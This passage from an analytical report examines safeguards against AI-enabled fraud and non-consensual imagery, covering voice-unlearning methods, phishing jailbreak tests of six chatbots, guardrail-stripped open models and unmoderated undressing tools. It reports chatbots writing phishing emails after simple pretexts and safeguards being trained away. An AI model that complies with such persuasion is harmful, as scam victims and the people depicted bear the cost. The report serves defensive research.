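- the number of attempts to clone well-known people, how many of them the company stopped in real time, and how many succeeded
- the company's own estimate, as a percentage, of how often it stops the cloning of such voices.

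ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including automated and human review and a block on the voices of celebrities and public figures. The statement contained none of these numbers. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios.

Full answers would be useful, particularly the division into before and after, because a ban that follows a successful scam does not help the victim. But a company can count only the attempts that it notices. Suppose it stopped 900 attempts before a clone existed and discovered another 100 later. It could report a success rate of 90%. If a further 1,000 clones had escaped its attention, the true rate would be

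900 / (900 + 100 + 1,000) = 45%

Outside testers could get closer to the true rate by trying to clone the voices of a known number of consenting people. They could also measure how often a service turns away people who want to clone their own voices, which the letters do not cover.

### Training a model to lose a voice

The checks discussed so far are separate from the model, so someone can run a copy without them. Speaker unlearning changes the model itself so that it can no longer reproduce chosen voices but can still reproduce others.

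Deleting a person's recordings from the training data and retraining the model does not prevent it from cloning their voice, because the user supplies a sample of the voice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) tested this with ten speakers, and the similarity between the speakers and their clones fell only from 0.708 to 0.687.

Their alternative, called Teacher-Guided Unlearning, trains the model to answer a protected voice with a random one. It starts with two copies of a finished speech model. One, the teacher, stays as it is, and the other learns from it as follows:

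1. The program takes a recording of a protected speaker and the text of what they said.
2. It gives the teacher only the text. Without a voice sample, the teacher speaks the words in a voice that depends on its random starting noise.
3. It gives the second copy both the text and the protected recording, and trains it to produce what the teacher produced.
4. In between, it trains the second copy on other speakers in the ordinary way, so that it does not forget how to imitate them.

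The model in the experiment, VoiceBox, generates speech by starting from noise and moving gradually towards a finished recording. Training teaches it to predict the direction of each move. In simplified notation, the loss for a protected speaker is the average of

‖*u*(*x̄*) − *v*(*w*, *y*, *x*ₚ)‖²

Here *x̄* is the teacher's recording in a random voice, and *w* is a mixture of that recording with noise. The correct direction towards *x̄* is *u*(*x̄*), and *v* is the direction that the model predicts from the mixture, the text *y* and the protected person's recording *x*ₚ. The loss is small when the model heads for the random voice despite having the protected one in front of it. The complete objective is

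*L* = 0.2 *L*ₒ + 0.8 *L*ₚ

where *L*ₚ is the loss for protected speakers and *L*ₒ the ordinary loss for others.

The random target matters because a model that always substituted the same voice, or always altered the original in the same way, might let someone trace its output back to the protected speaker.

| | Similarity, protected voices | Similarity, other voices | Word errors, protected voices | Word errors, other voices |
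|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Trained again without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

For comparison, Kim and colleagues also scored pairs of real recordings. Two recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average. Recordings of two different people averaged 0.09, with the middle half of those pairs between 0.02 and 0.17. The treated model's output scored 0.169, about as close to the protected speaker as a stranger with a somewhat similar voice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the study's 25 listeners rated the likeness to protected speakers at 4.44 for the original model and 1.28 for the treated one. They heard slightly worse sound quality from the treated model for protected voices and almost no change for others.

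The model remained nearly as good at cloning people who happen to sound like a protected speaker. For recordings with a similarity above 0.40 to a protected voice, the clones' score fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. This matters for over-refusal because a person should still be able to have her own voice cloned when a stranger with a similar voice has opted out.

The method requires a lot of training. The main experiment took 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model, and a company would have to train again as new requests arrived. Kim and colleagues tested up to ten protected speakers at a time, far fewer than a public service might have to handle.

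Kim and colleagues also tested relearning. After further training on about 15 minutes of speech from each of the ten speakers, the model could copy them again, with a similarity of 0.735. With one minute each, it still could not, and the similarity stayed at 0.162. In both cases the model became much worse at copying everyone else. Kim and colleagues conclude that nobody can restore the original model in this way, which is true, but an impersonator who wants only one voice does not need the original model. They also observe that a person with that much audio could train a different speech model instead. The protection may therefore be real for someone who has left a few short clips online, but weak for a podcaster or a politician. They did not try to get a protected voice out of the model without retraining it.

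### Steering a model away from a voice

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents TruS, a newer method that avoids the retraining. TruS leaves the weights of the speech model F5-TTS alone and changes its activations as it runs, much as ActErase does for images. It needs one recording of the person who wants protection.

In preparation, TruS runs the model on recordings of 30 other people, one each, and averages the activations. This gives a typical pattern *P* for every layer of the model and every step of generation. When someone asks for speech in a protected voice, the system compares the current activation *X* with the typical one and calculates the direction in which they differ:

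*S* = (*X* − *P*) / ‖*X* − *P*‖

Since *P* is an average over many speakers, *S* should mostly represent what is peculiar to this one. TruS then selects the layers and steps where the protected voice departs most from the average, and there it replaces the activation with

*X*′ = *X* − 1.2 (*X* · *S*) *S*

The product *X* · *S* measures how much of the activation lies in the direction *S*. A factor of 1 would remove exactly that part, and 1.2 subtracts slightly more. Limiting the change to selected layers and steps helps keep the words clear. Steering every layer instead reduced the similarity slightly more for voices from the training data, but raised word errors from 3.25% to 3.71%.

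| | Similarity before | Similarity with TruS | Word errors before | Word errors with TruS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected voices in the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| Protected voices not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

TruS works about equally well for people whom the model never encountered in training, who are also the most likely to ask for protection. For them, however, word errors rose by about 60%. In a separate test with emotional speech, the emotion was almost unchanged. Other people's voices keep their original quality, with a similarity of 0.678, because TruS does not intervene for them.

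A similarity of nearly 0.5 is still high. Lee and colleagues measured it with a different program from the one used in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, so 0.477 and 0.169 are not directly comparable. But Alania-2's developers measure similarity with a program of the same design as the TruS team's, and their consent check counts 0.45 as a match. The comparison is rough because the languages and recordings differ, but it suggests that many listeners might still recognise the protected person. Lee and colleagues do not report a listening test that could settle this.

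The TruS team also applied Teacher-Guided Unlearning to F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, the similarity was 0.510 for protected voices and had dropped from 0.678 to 0.549 for other voices. The method damaged the voices it should have kept almost as much as those it should have removed. Either it does not transfer well from VoiceBox or the team did not find the best way to train it, and only an independent comparison could show which. Lee and colleagues also state that the method cannot protect people outside the training data, but Kim and colleagues tested one such speaker and the similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. Each new person would still require more training.

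Lee and colleagues report no test of deliberate circumvention or relearning. They also assume that the system can identify samples from protected people. In practice it would have to compare every upload with a register of voices, and its mistakes would leave some protected people exposed and distort the speech of others who never opted out. A hosted service that can reliably recognise a protected voice could refuse the request, which protects the person better than generating a copy that keeps almost three quarters of its similarity score.

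Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the steering, as with similar methods for images. Teacher-Guided Unlearning is built into the weights, but it covers only people who opted out before the release. Someone who later learns that strangers are using her voice cannot have it removed from copies already downloaded.

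## Refusing requests that serve fraud

A consent check can stop someone from copying a stranger's voice, but many scams don't need a copied voice. A scammer can use a stock voice, send an email or show the victim a forged receipt, and the content may look ordinary.

Suppose that a dental practice's receptionist and a fraudster with a stolen list of patients send a chatbot the same request. Each asks for a polite text message from the practice that reminds a patient of an unpaid bill and leaves space for a payment link. The fraudster will add a link to a fake payment page, but a chatbot that has only the request to go on must treat the two alike. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that malicious and legitimate messages "can be identical in form". The deceit depends on who sends the message to whom, which happens after the chatbot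 has finished writing.

A company that cannot tell which nude pictures are harmful can forbid all nudity, but a company that sells a writing tool could not forbid payment reminders or requests for money to prevent fraud.

Some frauds are easier to recognise from their content than others. Ferraro (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, told a US Senate committee about three kinds of impersonation. A system may recognise the face in an advertisement with a faked celebrity. A caller who poses as a bank or tax office usually names it. But a message that imitates the victim's own grandson may contain only a first name and a request for help, much like a real message from him.

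### What a system can check

| What the system looks for | When it can act | Honest use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Wording typical of scams | Before generation, and again on the finished text | A bank's fraud warning, or a question about a suspicious message |
| A claim to be a named person or institution | Before generation, and again on the finished text or sound | An employee drafting a real notice |
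| Forged identity papers and receipts | Before generation on the request, afterwards on the picture | Film props and training material |
| Patterns across an account | Mostly after several generations | A translation agency or a sales team |

Users of ordinary text-to-speech services supply the exact words, so the service can check them before it produces any sound. A voice agent composes its own replies during a conversation, so there is no finished script to check, and the developer has to monitor the call as it happens.

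Consumer Reports recommended that voice companies automatically flag phrases common in scams. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, Senator Hassan asked the companies in April 2026 letters how often they update their lists of these phrases. Such lists can stop careless scammers, but others will reword their scripts.

In a chatbot, a phrase list can also turn away potential victims, because many people paste a suspicious message into ChatGPT and ask whether it is genuine. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. Blocking every request that contains scam wording could therefore stop more people seeking protection than scammers. The system has to distinguish a request to explain a message from a request to write one.

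A user's claim to represent a particular bank is more useful, because the developer could ask for evidence. The developer might allow notices in a bank's name only from the bank's verified business account. This would inconvenience employees who use personal accounts, and it would not prevent fraud in the name of invented companies.

Patterns across an account can reveal what no single request does. Suppose that a certain kind of request is *R* times as likely to come from a scammer's account as from an honest one. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then after *n* of them

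odds of a scammer = initial odds × *R*ⁿ

If one account in 1,000 on a service belongs to a scammer and *R* is 2, one such request raises the probability that an account is a scammer's from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would not justify a ban. Ten requests raise it to about 51%, and fifteen to 97%. In practice the requests are not independent, since a translator working for a dating site might make all fifteen in a morning. Scammers can also spread their work over several accounts, and a victim may have paid before the tenth request.

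### Forged documents in pictures

OpenAI's image cards have no separate results for fraud. The closest category in the September 2026 card for Images 2.5 is "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing". OpenAI tested this category with requests written to elicit violations, as it did for sexual content. The last column below leaves out requests that ended in a safe picture and gives the share of the rest that ended with an unsafe picture being shown.

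| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% | 20% |
| 2.5 Flare | 87.3% | 9.4% | 3.27% | 26% |
| 2.5 Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

For sexual requests, the corresponding share was between 0.6% and 2.3%. Among the requests that needed the safeguards, they therefore missed a far larger share of wrongdoing than of sexual content. Wrongdoing also had the highest rate of unsafe pictures shown among the nine categories for both versions of Images 2.5.

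The slight rise from Images 2.0 is not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a set of 245 requests, with six unsafe pictures from Images 2.0, eight from Flare and seven from Sunburst. With so few unsafe pictures, Sunburst's true rate on such requests could be from about 1.4% to 5.8%. The category also mixes violent and nonviolent offences, so the rate for forged documents alone could be much higher or lower.

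The 87% of pictures graded "safe" may also include some successful forgeries if the grader did not take the request into account. A grader can recognise a naked body from the picture alone, but a well-made fake receipt looks like a real one.

In a May 2026 account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a journalist describes using ChatGPT's then-new image model to make fake documents and screenshots, most of which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Google's tools also produced fakes, but the journalist found ChatGPT better at making them. One person's trial cannot show how often the safeguards fail.

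OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a network in Cambodia generated images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, among other things. Some of these should be easier to refuse than a payment reminder. Few private users need a realistic passport, and a developer can offer those who do an obvious specimen instead. Receipts are harder to refuse because small businesses issue them every day.

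### Chatbots and phishing emails

Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people reveal information or send money. In September 2025, Reuters (2025) published a test of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Reporters asked them for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused explicitly fraudulent requests, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext.

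The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then accepted it a few minutes later in a new conversation. ChatGPT and Meta AI also refused and then accepted another request, which Claude and Gemini refused consistently. Four of the six chatbots at first refused to produce fake messages from the US tax authority and major banks, but later produced them.

Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who worked with Reuters on the project, also ran a more systematic test with Simon Lermen. They sent 40 requests to each of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ten requests were openly fraudulent, ten asked for suspicious messages without stating a purpose, and twenty used one of two simple methods to get around the models' safeguards. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply contained phishing material, which counted even if the reply included a disclaimer.

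GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the four groups. A group contained only ten requests per model, so a result of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%. But even at 40%, someone who made five independent attempts would have a 92% chance of getting help at least once.

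The requests without a stated purpose raise the same problem as the dental practice. One type was for an urgent message from a relative who needed money. A model that wrote the message could count as failing, although a real relative might have made the request. Heiding and Lermen did not include a set of legitimate requests, so their results cannot show whether GPT-5 and Claude recognised fraud better or simply refused more.

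GPT-5's good result also seems to conflict with the experience of Reuters reporters, who "had little trouble" getting phishing emails from it. The results probably differ because Heiding and Lermen sent single requests, whereas the reporters could continue the conversation after a refusal. A test of single requests can therefore overstate the protection against someone who persists.

Reuters and Heiding then tested whether the emails worked. The reporters chose the nine that seemed most persuasive from several dozen, and Heiding sent them to 108 older volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. They lost no money, and the link led to an explanation of the study.

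Reuters compares this with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of simulated scam emails to their own employees. Of those emails, 5.8% succeeded. However, the 11% is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. The volunteers received 268 emails in all, so the share of emails that succeeded was

12 / 268 ≈ 4.5%

which is slightly lower than Proofpoint's figure. The two groups of recipients differed, so this does not mean that the AI emails were worse. But the study included no emails written by people and therefore cannot show that AI made the fraud more effective. The closest evidence is an earlier study led by Heiding, in which students clicked about as often on ChatGPT's phishing emails as on those by human authors.

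The 11% figure may also be too high or too low for a real campaign. Reuters notes that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised it. Heiding and Lermen suggest that the volunteers may have been unusually cautious because they knew they were in a study and received several messages within days.

These results describe the chatbots of 2025. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported its findings, but declined to describe the changes. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5, and its list of safety documents now includes several for the GPT-6 series. Newer models may judge intent better, but the same failure rate could do more harm because they also write better.

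### Scam calls and long conversations

Many scams develop over days of conversation rather than in a single phishing email. According to a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2025), researchers had shown by 2024 that voice agents could carry out scam calls without a human caller.

The testers who tried to make GPT-Live imitate real people also tried to elicit scams and manipulation. OpenAI reports that its measures against the problems they found held up in later rounds of testing, but its examples of those problems do not include scams. OpenAI also ran automated tests on deliberately difficult cases, in which it transcribed audio, generated the model's response and evaluated whether the response was safe. Such a test can catch a reply that openly asks for a password, but it is less suited to a scam in which every reply is friendly and harmless until the last one asks for money.

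Scammers have already used automated dialogue outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators in Cambodia generated some messages by prompting ChatGPT themselves and left others to an automated chatbot. To recognise such a scam, a safeguard would need to examine the whole conversation or, better, many conversations from the same account.

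### Whether refusals make a difference

People wrote convincing scam messages long before chatbots existed, so it is reasonable to doubt that a model's refusal to write one prevents any fraud. OpenAI's own investigators partly support this view. Jack Stubbs, who leads its work on scams, called the change chatbots have brought "an evolution rather than a revolution" in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. His colleague Michael Flossman told reporters in October 2025 that the cases OpenAI had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News.

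Much of what scammers ask for is also too ordinary to refuse. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts that translated short comments between Urdu and English for fraudsters offering fake jobs. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts that did similar work in Japanese, Chinese and English. In its October 2025 review, OpenAI found that scammers mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks like translation. A model that refused to translate flirtatious messages would stop few criminals and would turn away many couples with legitimate requests.

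A scammer can try another model when one refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. Heiding and Lermen found large differences between models, which suggests that switching was easy in 2025.

Against this, efficiency can matter a great deal in fraud. A scammer gains from approaching one more person if

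*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the person pays, *L* is the amount and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The company Hiya, which Ferraro cites, estimates that the average American victim of a fraud call lost $539. Suppose that a call takes a dollar's worth of a worker's time. It then pays only if more than one person in 539 falls for it. If an AI agent can make the call for five cents, one in about 10,800 is enough. Cheap attempts therefore make it profitable to pursue people whom scammers would once have left alone, even if the AI is no more persuasive than a human caller.

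Heiding and Lermen argue that AI lets criminals work in languages they do not speak and keep up a believable conversation for weeks. It can also make every email different, which defeats filters that search for copies of known scams. Three people whom criminals had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions.

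Realism matters most when the victim knows the person the scammer imitates. Ferraro describes an employee of a British multinational who joined a video call in early 2024 with what appeared to be the company's finance chief and other colleagues. They were AI-generated, but the call reassured the employee more than a well-written email could have, and the employee sent the criminals $25.6 million in fifteen transfers.

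Refusals are therefore likely to prevent the most harm where the scammer has no easy substitute, as with cloned faces and voices, forged identity papers and agents that run whole conversations. Refusing to write a short text may delay the scammer by only a minute. Refusing openly fraudulent requests is still worthwhile, because it inconveniences almost nobody else and alerts the developer to the account.

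### What the banned accounts show

Developers' threat reports are the best public evidence of what scammers do with hosted models. But they are biased, because a company can describe only the accounts it caught and chooses which cases to publish. If simple translation is common among banned accounts, that may be because more skilful users avoided detection.

The Cambodian network from the July 2026 report ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also posed as the police. Its messages suggest that it may have contacted hundreds of people, but OpenAI could not verify how much they lost. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, where some of the victims received their messages. When investigators examined the accounts, they found plenty of evidence. Besides the fake personas and forged papers, the operators used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and fines, and some conversations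 referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

Flossman said in 2025 that OpenAI's models refused when scammers' requests became clearly malicious, but the forged passports show that this did not always hold in the later case. The bans also show why a developer should not rely on refusals alone. Checking each request separately may let through a dating profile, a fake share certificate and a translated demand for payment, but investigators can connect them.

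Other accounts posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI reports that large scam centres often try to start again after a ban with small changes in their behaviour, which is one reason it shares information with companies such as Meta.

### The senators' questions

On 11 December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan and Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Perplexity, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The letter to Anthropic, available from the Joint Economic Committee, contains 16 questions and asks for answers by 14 January 2026. Several concern personal data. Those on fraud ask for

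- the company's spending on preventing scams and the number of people who work on it
- yearly figures for each model on violations, divided into those that the company's own tools detected and those that others reported
- the number of accounts suspended, and how the company stops banned users from returning
- the number of prohibited outputs, and how many of them came from requests that the rules allowed
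- how the company monitors for messages that imitate a bank or government agency, or that ask many people for money
- how it tells a business's mass mailing from a scam while respecting users' privacy.

The fourth request is especially useful because it would show how much fraud passes as ordinary content. It is also the hardest to answer, because a company whose model wrote the dental practice's reminder for a thief will probably never learn of it unless a victim, a bank or a messaging service reports the fraud.

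OpenAI said in a statement on the day of the letters that it acts against accounts used by scammers "hundreds of thousands of times a month" and that people use ChatGPT millions of times a month to spot scams, according to NBC News' *Senators demand answers from AI companies on how they're combating scammers*. The first figure counts actions, so it may include the same scammer many times under different names. It also doesn't show how many of the accounts had already been used to help defraud someone or how many belonged to honest users. No detailed written reply from any of the seven companies appears to be public.

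## Releasing weights, and the tools built on them

OpenAI could close the accounts of the scam network in Cambodia because the network reached the models through OpenAI's service. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control over anyone who downloads them. Those users can run the model without an account, decide which filters to use and train the model further.

### What changes on release

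Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit pictures. Kamachee and colleagues point out that the company had no practical way to enforce the terms, and that anyone who downloaded the model could easily switch off the filter.

Four months earlier, OpenAI had released DALL·E 2 as a hosted model. OpenAI said it filtered the training data, requests and results, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still obtained some explicit pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make sexual pictures of particular individuals. Variants of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making such pictures. The two models differed in their training data as well as in the release of weights, since Stability AI had trained its model on pornography.

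A consent check for voice cloning also disappears when the weights are released. A trained refusal is part of the weights, but users can train it away. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their guardrails. The tags do not show how well each removal worked. The article is about cyberattacks, but a chatbot that no longer refuses is also useful for writing phishing emails.

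People who adapt an image model rarely retrain all of it. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, *B* might be 1,000 by 10 and *A* 10 by 1,000. The addition then consists of 20,000 numbers instead of a million, so people can share an adapter as a small file. An adapter can supply a person's likeness while the model it modifies supplies the sexual content, so different people may have made the adapter and the model.

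Newer models often don't need an adapter for the person. A video model that can animate a single photograph works about as well on a private individual as on a celebrity. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual AI content on the message board 4chan, attributes 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan models. Wan's share was 61.0% for videos of celebrities and 70.7% for videos of other people.

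### Weights that resist fine-tuning

A developer can try to train a model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. One approach is to simulate the attack during training. A program copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on prohibited material or a harmless substitute, and measures how well the copy has learned it. The program then adjusts the original so that the next copy will learn less, and repeats the cycle.

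Let *θ* be the weights that the developer will release and *A*(*θ*) the weights after the rehearsed attack. In simplified form, the developer looks for the *θ* that minimises

*L*ₖ(*θ*) − *λ* *L*ₚ(*A*(*θ*))

*L*ₖ is the model's error on content it should keep, and *L*ₚ is the attacked copy's error on prohibited content, which the developer wants to be large. The developer chooses *λ* to set the balance between the two.

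The main weakness is that the rehearsals differ from real attacks. They have to be short, because the program must calculate how a change to the original would have affected every later step of the fine-tuning. A real attacker can train for longer, collect more pictures or use another method, so a defence can do well in its own test and still fail against a different attack.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues proposed a method for image models that ties the erased concept to related harmless ones, so that fine-tuning the concept back in also damages the model's ability to produce those. But an attacker who wants only one kind of picture may not mind that the model has become worse at others.

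The strongest evidence of resistance to fine-tuning comes from language models, where *Deep Ignorance* found data filtering far more durable than safeguards added after training. Filtered image models did not show the same durability in experiments by Creţu and colleagues. For speech, the closest evidence is the relearning test of Teacher-Guided Unlearning, in which fifteen minutes of speech per person restored the protected voices but one minute did not. However, that method was designed to remove voices, not specifically to withstand fine-tuning.

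A convincing test would try several kinds of fine-tuning, including adapters, and report the cost of the cheapest one that succeeded. It would also check that harmless fine-tuning still works, because allowing others to adapt a model is a main reason to release its weights. Even then, resistance to fine-tuning would be of little use if the released model could already turn photos of clothed people into nude images.

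### Unfiltered tools on Hugging Face

Whoever runs a released model can put filters back around it. Hugging Face, for example, offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without installing anything. The model's developer, the Space's creator and Hugging Face could each add safeguards.

The European nonprofit AI Forensics investigated how often the creators did so. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They then had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. This review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

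About 3% of the Spaces, or roughly 15, checked the finished picture or video, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how often the language model misread the code, and the model could have missed filters that ran elsewhere. If it missed as many filters as it found, the share would still be only about 6%.

They next tested whether the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces could undress someone. They sent nine models the same undisguised request with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven complied. One request per model is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the other two models might have complied with a different request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. However, Mindgard's reports suggest that persistent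 users can sometimes get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but always returned an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones (about 61% of all submissions) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. About 53 of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

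Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high for image-editing Spaces in general. Users who received an error message may have reworded their requests and tried again. The team removed duplicates but did not record accounts, so a few persistent users could have sent many of the submissions. They also could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

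Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. Hassan's letter cites the company's response to WIRED, which first reported the study. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' adoption of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried, how many such tools it had found and how many it had removed.

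A platform can find dangerous tools by testing them directly, without inspecting every request. Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, report that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used the same software framework, which lets a program send them requests automatically. They built a system that found several Spaces that could undress people in images.

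They propose testing whether the face in the result matches the face in the uploaded picture and whether the result is sexual. This would distinguish a real person's likeness from an invented figure, but it would miss celebrities whom a model can draw without an uploaded picture. Nudity detectors would also miss degrading pictures in which the person remains dressed. The creator of a Space could change it after it passed, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests.

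By August 2026 Hugging Face also hosted a small filter that Space creators can add to their tools. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes it as a minimal step for developers with little computing power, prompted partly by new rules in the EU and elsewhere. The filter processes only the request, so it cannot account for the picture or whether the person consented.

The filter was about 99% accurate on a test set of 971 requests, 70 of them risky. That is about ten mistakes, and if all of them were missed risky requests, the filter let through one in seven. Many of the risky examples were AI-written, and real users may phrase things differently. The model card listed 28 downloads in a month. Using the filter is voluntary, so it can help a careless developer, but someone who built a Space to undress people has no reason to install it.

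### Models made to depict one person

Hugging Face and its competitor Civitai also host models and adapters for download, including many made to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 models on Civitai that creators had tagged "Celebrity", with nearly 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global stars to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

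The team labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from the two sites by hand. They examined about 2,000 that depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. Nothing suggested that the women had consented. Making such an adapter took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

The count does not show how many of the models people used for pornography. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so the team looked for signs of sexual purpose in tags and descriptions, and found them in many models but not all. Downloads are also an uncertain measure of harm, because one person may never use a model they download, while another may make thousands of pictures with it. The count also leaves out models shared privately.

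Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would remove all models of identifiable people. The Oxford team welcomed the ban in an amendment to its press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes it to pressure from payment processors. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

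That month, journalists sent Hugging Face links to several of them, including one designed to make sexual pictures of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* reports that the company removed some but not all of them, and did not ban the people who had uploaded the most. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report any they found.

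### Undressing apps

Most people who want to undress someone in a photograph do not need to download a model, because websites and mobile apps do it for them. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, tested how easily a child could find such apps (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*, 2026). It created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair.

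Researchers entered 14 search terms, some explicit and others as general as a request for a photo editor, and tested the first 15 apps from each search on AI-generated pictures of women. The stores blocked some of the explicit terms, but the accounts still gave access to 135 apps that the researchers classed as undressing apps. Parental controls did not stop the boy from downloading dozens of them. Both stores base age ratings on developers' descriptions of their own apps, so a developer can make an app available to children by leaving out what it can do.

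According to the analytics company AppMagic, people had downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times and spent $3.9 billion on them. Nobody knows what share of either total was related to undressing. The searches included general terms for photo and video editing, so many of the apps probably have ordinary uses.

In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, written for the publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2025) examined 85 websites that charge users to digitally undress people in photos. He estimated their combined revenue at up to $36 million a year.

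| | Tech Transparency Project, October 2026 | Mantzarlis, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | 135 mobile apps that could undress people in tests | 85 websites that sell undressing |
| Revenue | $3.9 billion to date, from all uses of the apps | Up to $36 million a year |
| Average for each app or site | $29 million to date | Up to $420,000 a year |

The average app has therefore earned nearly as much as all 85 websites together might earn in a year, so undressing probably does not account for most of the app revenue. But an ordinary photo editor that undresses people on request may be worse than a specialised site in one respect, because a parent who sees it on a child's phone will not suspect anything.

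Three days after the Tech Transparency Project contacted Apple, the company announced an explicit ban on apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and stricter rules against hidden features. It said some developers add undressing functions after Apple has reviewed an app. Google said it had restricted related searches and suspended apps that broke its rules. But apps that the companies removed from their stores still worked on the test phones.

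### Whether refusals only send users elsewhere

Anyone whom ChatGPT refuses can turn to one of these apps, a Space or a downloaded model. According to the displacement argument, refusals by large services therefore protect nobody. This follows only if almost everyone who receives a refusal succeeds elsewhere. If *N* people would have made a prohibited picture with the service and a share *d* of them make it with another tool, the refusals still prevent

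*N* (1 − *d*)

people from making one. With 1,000 such people and a *d* of 90%, that is 100. The disagreement is really about the size of *d*, which none of the studies described here measured.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examines how much risk open models add to what people could already do. It finds that a 2023 study of undressing services gives evidence that open models increased the use of these services, but does not compare open models with closed ones or with older tools such as Photoshop.

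The history of these tools suggests that more people make abusive images when it takes less effort. Before 2022, making a convincing fake nude took time and skill. Kamachee and colleagues describe how open models, adapters and simple interfaces removed the need for both, and how the targets expanded from celebrities to anyone with a few photographs online. US reports of child exploitation involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect better detection and reporting, and the total includes offences other than image generation. Still, the number of people who wanted such material is unlikely to have grown fourteenfold in a year.

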